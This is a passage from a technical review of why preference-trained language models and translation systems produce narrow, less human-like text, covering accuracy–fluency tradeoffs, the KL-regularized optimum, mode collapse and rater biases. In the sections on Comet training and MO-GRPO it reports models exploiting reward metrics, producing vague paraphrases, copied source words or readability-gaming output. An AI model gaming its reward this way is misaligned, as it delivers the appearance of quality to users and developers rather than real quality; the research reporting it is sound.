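Flamich and colleagues estimated the curve using the 2024 English–German test from WMT, an annual conference whose organizers test translation systems on shared texts. For each English sentence, they generated 1,024 candidate translations with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured accuracy with chrF in one experiment and Comet in another.

For naturalness they used log-perplexity, the average negative log probability per token, under Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The distance from natural German was the absolute difference between a system's average and that of 20,000 entries from a German news corpus. They then selected the candidate with the highest value of

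accuracy + β × (average log probability per token)

for each sentence, and repeated this for values of β from 0.0001 to 10,000. As β rose, the selected translations became more predictable and less accurate, along a concave curve.

Maximizing a weighted sum of any two scores and varying the weight always traces a concave frontier, so this shape does not confirm the theorem, although Flamich and colleagues think it does. The experiment does show that the candidates with the best accuracy scores were usually not the most predictable ones.

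The curve is also optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues explain in an appendix, because their selection rule uses the reference translation, which no real translator has. Using candidates from only one model has the opposite effect, since better translations may exist outside the sample. All systems submitted to WMT24 still fell below the curve, and those that human judges rated highest were closest to it.

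### Is predictable text natural?

Log-perplexity is a crude substitute for a divergence. If P is the language model's distribution, the average negative log probability of a system's texts is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

The second term is the system's own entropy, so a system can improve its score just by becoming less varied. A model that always answers the rainy-Sunday question with the film averages 0.92 nats under the human distribution, so it scores as more human than people themselves, who average 1.28.

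Flamich and colleagues discuss this problem. One remedy is to subtract the entropy, but that requires each system's probabilities, which the WMT data do not include. They suggest estimating the entropy from how well a program such as Zip compresses the translations. They also show that a closely related measure, based on perplexity instead of its logarithm, is an averaged-critic distance for a particular family of random critics. Taking the difference from the corpus average also helps, because text that is too predictable then counts as unnatural. But two sets of texts can have the same average and otherwise be completely different.

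Log-perplexity also agrees only weakly with human ratings of fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter et al., 2025) examined pairs of systems in which human raters judged one more faithful and the other more fluent. Log-perplexity under a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, favored the more fluent system in 62% of these pairs, while chance would give 50%.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on literal translations and another on idiomatic ones. The ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to a Chinese translation correctly identified it as literal or idiomatic 96% of the time on text like the training data. The probability under the idiomatic model alone did no better than chance.

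### Why the two qualities rise together and then conflict

Flamich and colleagues also used human ratings, which avoid the problems of log-perplexity. Under a system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation with a category and a severity. Flamich and colleagues sorted the categories into adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, and scored each WMT24 system on both. Adequacy and fluency rose together among weak systems but moved in opposite directions among the best, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

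Better training can correct a weak system's mistakes and improve both scores. At the frontier, no available system is better on both, so raising one score means lowering the other. According to Flamich and colleagues, this is why optimizing for a metric such as BLEU first makes translations more natural and later makes them less so. But the two scores always rank the systems on an observed frontier in opposite orders, because a system that scored worse than another on both would not be on it. The opposite rankings therefore do not show that these systems are near a limit that no future system could pass.

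Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found a similar reversal among individual sentences. They collected several translations of each source sentence, with ratings out of 25. The translations included three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book."

| German verb | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| gab ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
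| habe … ausgestellt ("have issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| stellte … aus ("issued", in a tense typical of formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

For most source sentences, the more accurate translations had lower fluency ratings. Across all sentences in the WMT data, however, accuracy and fluency ratings had a positive correlation of 0.39. Both patterns can hold because translations of easier sentences tend to do well on both ratings.

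Lim and colleagues explain the conflict with Bayes' rule. The probability of a translation y given a source x satisfies

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

They treat p(x|y), the probability of recovering the source from the translation, as accuracy and p(y) as fluency. Good translations of one sentence all have nearly the highest possible p(y|x), so the product p(x|y)p(y) is almost constant, and a translation that scores higher on one factor must score lower on the other. When they estimated these probabilities with a translation model, most sentences showed the expected conflict between accuracy and fluency. But the sentences with strong conflicts in the model's probabilities were not the ones with strong conflicts in human ratings, so the explanation may not account for the ratings. Part of the conflict in human ratings could come from the scoring method, because each marked error counts against only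 one of the two qualities.

How an error is categorized can also be arbitrary. Lim and colleagues count terminology errors as accuracy errors, whereas Flamich and colleagues count inappropriate terms as fluency errors in their English–German and Japanese–Chinese data. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, warn that this sorting is subjective and that the balance between accuracy and fluency varies widely with the systems in a dataset. Across five WMT datasets, Shayegh and colleagues found that the more adequate system was the less fluent one in 26% to 33% of system pairs.

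### The Unbabel system and training on Comet

The translation company Unbabel entered a system in WMT24 that led the automatic rankings, but human judges preferred other systems. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to the tradeoff, arguing that Unbabel had optimized its system for Comet, which gave it strong adequacy at the expense of fluency. Shayegh and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. The Comet metrics they tested matched the adequacy ranking in 67% to 78% of the pairs where adequacy and fluency conflicted.

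But human totals favor adequacy even more, agreeing with it in 86% of those pairs, so people should also have rated a very faithful system highly. Another possible explanation is that the system learned to exploit weaknesses in the metric. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on Comet-type scores alone made a model produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, while its BLEU score fell quickly. In *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on Comet raised a general quality score from 74.5 to 78.3 but lowered the share of correctly translated names and titles from 20.2% to 18.9%. Training on an "accuracy metric" can therefore reduce accuracy, and the tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness doesn't explain that effect.

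Flamich and colleagues recognize that neural metrics don't belong entirely to one side of the tradeoff. In the WMT24 data, these metrics kept rising with human fluency for longer than BLEU-type metrics did, so the researchers expect a milder tradeoff with them. They still maintain that a conflict must eventually appear, because their argument applies to any metric.

### Training for both qualities

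Developers of image compression systems often train them directly for accuracy and realism, using a second network that learns to distinguish their outputs from real images. Flamich and colleagues note that this is difficult for text, because words are discrete and the second network's feedback doesn't pass easily through them. Developers of translation systems have instead added naturalness to the reward.

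*Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes a system that translates English literature into Dutch and is trained with rewards for both naturalness and preserving content. The best version's translations had a richer vocabulary and more of the properties of human-written text, with no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, since a system below the frontier can improve one quality without harming the other. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) offers a reason why current systems might be below the frontier. It traces much of their unnatural wording to translationese in the supervised fine-tuning examples. Better examples could fix this without reducing accuracy.

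Combining rewards can fail if one is easier to exploit. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method, given rewards for accuracy and readability, exploited the readability reward. In Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a language model scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately, but training still adds these scores into a single reward.

Google trained its TranslateGemma models with several quality metrics and a language-model judge that penalized any phrase a native speaker would be unlikely to use. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares translations from the largest model with those from the Gemma 3 model it was based on. Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in the new model's translations for seven of ten language pairs. The two models were about equal on both pairs that involved translating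 into German. The new model was worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds.

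## The case that the training objective itself asks for narrow output

The theorems about images and translation compare a system's output with an original or a corpus. Another argument for a tradeoff requires no such comparison. It finds the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective that developers use in preference training and checks how widely that solution spreads its probability. If the solution is narrow, better algorithms and more computing power will only bring a model closer to narrow output.

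### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the objective is E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref). Its solution multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by an exponential function of the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

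r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this expression into the objective gives

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the model equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls π\* the reward-tilted reference.

Suppose the reference model copies people perfectly on the rainy-Sunday question, where the judge gives bread 2, the film 1, bed 0 and the oven −1. The exact solutions are:

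| β | Film | Bed | Bread | Oven | Average score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 41.1% | 27.9% | 22.7% | 8.4% | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.0% | 0.1% | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.009% | under 0.001% | 99.991% | under 0.001% | 2.00 | 0.001 |

These solutions are efficient in the sense that no distribution can score higher than π\* without moving further from the reference in reverse KL. At β = 1, the average score is 1.38 and the reverse KL divergence from the human distribution is 0.32 nats. The model that leaned toward bread in the earlier example scored lower, at 1.3, and was further away, at 0.41 nats. The solution equals the reference only if every reply that the reference can produce has the same reward.

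Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### Pure reward maximization and Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing average reward with no penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, which gives the same reply every time. Moving probability from a lower-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one always raises the average, so if one reply has the highest score, the optimum always gives that reply. If several replies tie for the top, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that always gives the same reply. The same argument applies even if the scores perfectly reflect everyone's tastes, so the collapse doesn't depend on flaws in the reward.

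Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution above, which results from adding the KL penalty, as Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, one starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Training then amounts to approximating a posterior distribution, a technique called variational inference.

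The following procedure produces the same posterior. It draws a reply from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score. If it rejects the reply, it draws again. With β = 1, the procedure keeps every bread reply, 37% of film replies, 14% of bed replies and 5% of oven replies. With β = 0.1, it keeps every bread reply but only one film reply in 22,000.

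The Bayesian reading justifies the penalty but doesn't guarantee varied output, because a posterior is narrow whenever the evidence is strong. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.1 has the same effect as counting each piece of evidence ten times, and setting β = 0.01 has the same effect as counting it a hundred times. Counting survey data this way would make a statistician far too confident in the result.

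### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study how probable two replies are relative to each other in the optimum. Z cancels from the ratio, which leaves

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the reference model gives two replies equal probability, then for a given β their odds depend only on the reward gap and grow exponentially with it. A gap of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 is close to indifference, since the judge would prefer the higher-reward reply only 52.5% of the time.

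When the reference probabilities differ too, β determines whether the more common reply or the higher-scoring one is more likely. The film is twice as common as bread among people, but bread scores one point more, so the film is more likely when β is above 1/log 2, or about 1.44, and bread is more likely below that. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two good answers whose rewards were 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted that the better but rarer answer would become the more likely one as β fell below 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

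*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a possible reply to this argument. It proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the KL-regularized optimum does too, and concludes in a corollary that the trained model can't collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution. The proof is correct, because an exponential is never zero. But keeping every reply possible is much weaker than keeping the replies in proportion. In the rainy-Sunday example, one person in ten gives the oven reply. At β = 0.1, the optimum still gives it some probability, but only about one in 21 trillion, so in practice no user would see it.

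Full support is also nearly automatic. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that the usual output layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. A model trained with no penalty also has full support, so full support can't be evidence that the penalty preserves variety. Forward KL divergence does detect the loss of variety. Measured from the human distribution to the optimum, it is 0.37 nats at β = 1 and 11.4 nats at β = 0.1.

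Real prompts have far more than four possible replies, so the outcome depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes between them. The optimum concentrates on replies whose rewards are within a few multiples of β of the best one, unless the reference model makes those replies extremely rare. The output can remain varied if thousands of differently worded replies fall in that range, but if the reward model scores each wording slightly differently, a small β turns those differences into strong preferences. As a rough guide, if the rewards of the reference model's responses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.1 would have an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference model's and a KL divergence of 50 nats from it. Real rewards are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far out, and developers can stop training long before a model gets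 there, so the formula is a more reliable guide to the direction of training than to the properties of a finished model.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions

If two replies have the same reward, the last term of the ratio formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimum as under the reference model, for any β. Equal rewards are common when developers train models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.

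GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward replies have a high probability. By that standard, a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives should become more common. Lowering β doesn't help, because it raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor.

The same property helps if the goal is to match people. Suppose the judge gives 1 to both the film and bread and 0 to the other two replies. At β = 0.1, the optimal model suggests the film about two-thirds of the time and bread one-third, the same 2-to-1 ratio as among people. The result is the human distribution with the rejected replies removed. Its total variation distance from the original human distribution is 0.4, the share of people whose replies the judge rejected. So the objective itself doesn't force a model to favor one acceptable reply over another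 unless the judge scores them differently or the reference model already favored one.

### Why changing the penalty's direction is not enough

Because a language model is flexible enough to approximate almost any distribution, the shape of its target matters more than the direction of the KL divergence used to train it. Many researchers instead attribute narrow output to reverse KL, which they describe as "mode seeking", and recommend the "mass covering" forward direction. Their intuition comes from fitting simple curves to complicated data. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one hump, and minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple to fit the data. A language model can approach a two-humped target by minimizing either divergence.

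Changing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) changes the target itself. The new optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number slightly larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A reply's probability now falls in inverse proportion to the gap between its reward and Λ, instead of exponentially. In the rainy-Sunday example with β = 0.1, the model gives 94.3% bread, 3.9% film, 1.5% bed and 0.3% oven. The less popular replies are common enough for users to notice, but bread still dominates, and at β = 0.01 it reaches 99.4%. Equally rewarded replies again keep the reference model's proportions. A forward penalty therefore reduces the concentration but doesn't ensure that all good answers are common.

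GX-Chen and colleagues add that some developers may have used a forward penalty by accident. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, may have estimated the forward divergence when its designers intended the reverse.

### How a modest majority becomes near unanimity

The formula can also be written in terms of the people who supply the preferences. Slocum and colleagues consider a prompt with two possible replies, of which a share p of raters prefers the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log [p/(1 − p)]. Dividing it by β and taking the exponential gives odds of

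[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training thus raises the odds of the raters' choice to the tenth power at β = 0.1 and the hundredth power at β = 0.01. If the reference model is evenly split, the results are:

| Raters who prefer the first reply | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

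Slocum and colleagues apply the result to wording as well as to opinions. They argue that even when raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy will use it nearly all the time. That is true at β = 0.01, where a 52–48 split becomes 99.97% to 0.03%. At β = 0.1 the same split becomes only 69–31, so their claim depends on β being near the lower end of the range that developers use.

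Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrow output to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities. It equals the cross-entropy of the model's replies under the reference model, which penalizes text that is unlikely under that model, minus the entropy of the trained model. Because β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model depart from the reference also lowers the reward for variety. They propose giving the two quantities separate coefficients. However, the output narrows when the penalty is weak compared with the differences in reward, and removing the penalty entirely makes the optimum a single reply, so it is misleading to blame the penalty alone.

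Even at β = 1, the raters' preferences shift the model's output away from the proportions in human text. If 70% of people write the first of two replies and 60% of raters prefer it, the optimal model gives that reply 78% of the time. The share would stay at 70% only if the raters were evenly split.

There is also a case for amplifying majorities. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters choose the better of two replies and the rest make a mistake, a model that gives the better reply 98% of the time has corrected the mistakes, as a majority vote would. The objective treats errors and real differences of opinion the same way because the recorded choices look identical.

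### Reward against probability in large samples

Tan and colleagues derive a different consequence from the same formula. They compare the reward of an aligned model's text with its log-probability under the prior, which is the same model before preference training. For every reply,

log π\*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where p is the prior. Now draw a large number of replies from π\* and average both sides. By the law of large numbers, the average on the left settles near the negative of the model's entropy, which is a fixed number. Z is fixed too. Hence

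average log p(y) + (average reward)/β ≈ constant

If one large sample has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the prior must be lower. The relationship is linear, and average reward rises by β units for each nat that average log-probability falls. Tan and colleagues prove that the chance of a sample falling outside any fixed margin around this line shrinks at least as fast as one over the sample size. For transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, it shrinks exponentially.

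But with one model and one way of sampling, the average reward and the average log-probability each converge to a fixed value as the sample grows, so all large samples lie near one point on the line. To move along it, Tan and colleagues change the sampling method. The best-known setting is temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises the probabilities to the power 1/T before each draw. High temperatures flatten the distribution, and low ones sharpen it.

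Their explanation covers special samplers that have the same effect as adjusting the prior first and applying the reward afterwards. A high temperature then makes the prior flatter, so improbable replies with high rewards come up more often. Ordinary temperature acts on the whole trained model and flattens the effect of the reward too. In the rainy-Sunday example with β = 1, the two give different results:

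| Temperature | Adjusting the prior only: average log-probability | Average score | Adjusting the whole model: average log-probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 1.24 | −1.36 | 1.60 |
| 1 | −1.32 | 1.38 | −1.32 | 1.38 |
| 2 | −1.38 | 1.44 | −1.34 | 1.09 |

Adjusting the prior produces almost the predicted line, with reward rising as log-probability falls. Adjusting the whole model does not, because lowering its temperature always raises log-probability plus reward/β, the sum that the formula treats as constant. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether ordinary temperature trades reward for probability.

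Tan and colleagues tested it on a preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used 1,000 prompts, two responses per prompt and 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the average log-probability and raised the average reward, and the correlation between the two averages was −0.93. They calculated the correlation from 50,000 samples, which they created by redrawing from the 2,000 responses in each combination. Samples from the same combination are nearly identical, so the evidence amounts to 25 points from one model.

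Among individual responses, the relationship was reversed, and more probable responses tended to have higher rewards (rank correlation 0.38). Lim and colleagues found a similar reversal in translation.

As in the translation experiments, average log-probability doesn't measure how well a model matches human text, because narrow output can raise it. Along the line Tan and colleagues found, higher reward came with text that was less likely under the prior, but a model could move along that line while its output became either narrower or more varied.

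### How training can narrow output further than the objective requires

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. According to the formula, training should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. Yet across a range of β values, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. Most runs ended on 1, which the model had favored from the start, but some ended on 2, which is not the optimum for any value of β. Something in the training process must have narrowed the output further.

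Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how probabilities change during training. They consider a model that gives each outcome i a score and sets its probability p_i in proportion to the exponential of that score. Let a_i be the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the odds of two outcomes change at the rate

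d/dt log (p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each response's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, because a model learns more from the responses it produces more often. If two responses are equally good, the more common one gains probability faster, so its lead grows.

The effect can be large. Suppose the film and bread each earn a reward of 1, and all other replies count as a single outcome that earns 0. The model starts with the human shares, which are 40% for the film, 20% for bread and 40% for everything else. The equation implies that the ratio of film to bread is about 8 to 1 by the time 99% of the model's replies earn the reward, and about 23 to 1 at 99.9%. At the KL-regularized optimum, the ratio would still be 2 to 1, because the two replies earn the same reward.

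The paper's abstract describes the change in the log odds as linear in the difference between two rewards, which would mean that equally rewarded replies keep their original ratio. The theorem implies that they do not, and it is correct for ordinary gradient ascent on the scores. But Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they call collapse inevitable even with KL regularization. The KL penalty changes the objective, and with exact gradients the only distribution with full support at which training can stop is the reweighted reference. Their description of the penalty as a force that only opposes collapse and needs careful tuning is more defensible. To avoid relying on the penalty, they propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability.

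If every response earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. Real training can still lose variety, because it estimates the gradient from a limited number of random responses. For example, a model that gives two answers equally often might draw six of one and four of the other in ten responses. If it moves toward those proportions, the next ten responses are drawn from the shifted distribution. These steps cancel out on average, but the proportions keep drifting, and an answer that stops being drawn is no longer reinforced.

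Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, its expected entropy falls even though its average parameter update is zero. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of each step. The result holds even if every response earns a reward of −1, which might be expected to make the output more varied by penalizing common answers. They also found that methods that reduce the noise in the updates, such as subtracting the average reward of a group of responses, slow the loss of entropy.

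*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of variety in a task where the correct answers could be counted. The researchers trained a small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, usually with several valid routes between two points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and stayed there, but it produced fewer and fewer different correct routes until it gave only one for each pair of points. With a penalty, it continued to produce many routes, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%. A stronger penalty increased variety and reduced accuracy. The researchers conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable but holds back a weak one, because correct steps that were rare at the start stay rare.

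But entropy can fall without good answers disappearing. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of a model's responses into the spread among correct responses, the spread among incorrect ones, and a small term for the uncertainty about whether a response will be correct. In their experiments on mathematics problems, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore has lower total entropy even if its correct solutions are as varied as before.

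## The case that judges' tastes move the text

The KL-regularized objective makes high-scoring replies more common, but the judges determine which replies score high. If they prefer some text that people rarely write to text that people often write, training makes the rare text more common. On this view, the departure from human text results from the tastes of particular judges, and it would shrink if developers used judges with different tastes.

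### Do readers prefer text that people wrote?

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) began by testing how well people recognize machine-written text. Its 19 annotators all had experience with language models and judged texts in their native languages. They examined nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, usually by picking the human text from a pair. They were right 87.6% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on Russian news. The study found that human texts contained more specific names, dates and figures, and varied more in length, structure and mood.

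Ten annotators then chose the texts they liked best from six datasets in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. For each item, they could choose a human text, a machine text from an ordinary prompt or a machine text from a prompt designed to produce more human-like writing, or reject all three. They chose the human text about half the time, mainly when they could recognize it. On Russian news, the annotator who had identified every human text favored human writing, while two less accurate annotators favored machine writing. On summaries and tweets, where human and machine texts were harder to tell apart, annotators chose machine text at least two-thirds of the time.

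But two of the three texts in each item were machine-written, so someone choosing at random would also pick a machine text two-thirds of the time. The results on summaries and tweets are therefore weak evidence that annotators prefer machine writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators who recognize human text are biased toward it. Poor machine text may also be both easier to recognize and less pleasant to read. Annotators described the human essays as more coherent and sincere, and the machine essays as wordy and shallow. On 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, three of four annotators preferred the machine's replies, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited.

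In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 100 annotators from a university compare 134 answers written by language models with real answers to the same questions from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. For each pair, the annotators chose which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. By majority vote, the model's answer looked less human in 93.3% of pairs but was preferred in 60.4%. These percentages imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs, most annotators preferred the model's answer even though most thought the other looked more human.

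The preference result is less certain than the human-likeness result. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52.0% to 68.3%, and a majority vote counts a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous one. Annotators answered both questions on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other, as the researchers acknowledge. The annotators all came from one university. The benchmark's human answers ranged from the least to the most upvoted for each question, so the models were not competing only with the best human writing.

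The same experiment provides some evidence that readers didn't prefer the answers because they looked artificial. It also included answers from models that had seen a real answer as an example, and answers from which a program had removed overexplained passages.

| Model's answers | Judged more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 6.7% | 60.4% |
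| Written after seeing a real example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Revised to remove overexplanation | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The confidence intervals for preference overlap, so the revisions may not have made the answers more popular. But the revisions did make the answers look much more human, with no visible loss of preference. Preference should have fallen if readers had wanted an artificial style.

### A less human tone

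In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) studied tone, one part of human-likeness. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the ratio of a text's probability after "He said" or "She said" to its probability after "It said". The text's score is the logarithm of this ratio. "Hello!" scores above zero because it sounds like something a person would say, while computer code scores below zero.

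In all five preference datasets examined, the preferred responses had a less human tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models. Preferred responses scored 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08, making the preferred responses about 4% less human-like on this measure. For greetings, the preferred responses had a slightly more human tone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

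A 4% difference is small, and it may not come from tone alone, since a response that opens with "Happy to help!" may also be longer and less informative. To test tone more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to sound less human. Annotators preferred its responses for 40% of 500 prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some annotators liked the new responses because they were less wordy. Others disliked the original model's claims to feelings it could not have. That objection would not apply to the same words from a person, so part of this preference depends on knowing that a machine wrote the text.

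Whether the shift is toward or away from human text also depends on which human text is the standard. People's answers had a more human tone than models' answers to the same prompts, but models' answers had a more human tone than ordinary web pages. A judge who favors a less human tone therefore makes a model sound less like people answering questions and more like web pages.

### Different judges reward different text

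If judges' tastes cause the shift, changing the judge should change the direction of the shift. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared language models' judgments with the votes of real users. They collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions and ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because votes also depend on how many people see a question.

Four language models then tried to predict these rankings for sets of four answers. The average rank correlation with users' votes ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. The models identified the most popular answer 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

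The researchers also asked models to write answers intended to reach four levels of popularity. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations when asked for more popular answers. In DeepSeek's answers, the correlation between explicit reasoning and intended popularity was above 0.5 for every type of question tested. In real answers, explicit reasoning's correlation with actual popularity was between −0.11 and 0.00. Emotional appeal and memorable wording were more closely linked to users' votes. Training a model to score well with a language-model judge could therefore produce more explanation than these users reward.

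Votes measure taste imperfectly because early answers and well-known authors have an advantage. The university annotators also preferred the models' direct answers to real ones, even though those answers contained more explicit reasoning. People comparing two answers side by side may want something different from people scrolling through a website.

### A taste for familiar text

Judges can also change a model's output without favoring an artificial style. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to find text truer and better when it is easy to process.

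They measure how typical a reply is by its log-probability under a base model and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. There is also a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which reply is better.

The optimum of the KL-regularized objective multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β). The typicality term therefore contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

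π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one. Among equally useful replies, this has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a lower temperature, so common replies gain probability at the expense of rare ones. If judges had no bias toward familiar text, these replies would keep the reference model's proportions.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured how much the helpfulness ratings depended on log-probability. The estimates were both clearly above zero, at 0.57 when they calculated the probabilities with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base.

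Suppose that all four rainy-Sunday replies are equally useful and the reference model copies people. If α = 0.57 applies to the log-probability of the whole reply, the optimum is:

| β | Exponent | Film | Bed | Bread | Oven | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 47.9% | 30.5% | 16.1% | 5.4% | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 86.6% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.43 |

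The film reply was twice as common as the bread reply, and at β = 0.1 it becomes about 100 times as common, although neither reply is better.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect for longer replies. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For replies that are all T tokens long, the consistent exponent is 1 + α/(βT). With 100-token replies, it is only 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01. The bias still sharpens the distribution, but much less than an exponent of 6.7 would.

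The estimate may also reflect a justified preference for clear writing, not just a taste for familiarity. Of two equally correct responses, one can be garbled or hard to follow. That response will usually be less probable under a base model, and raters have good reason to find it less helpful. Matching responses on correctness alone doesn't separate this judgment from a bias toward familiar text.

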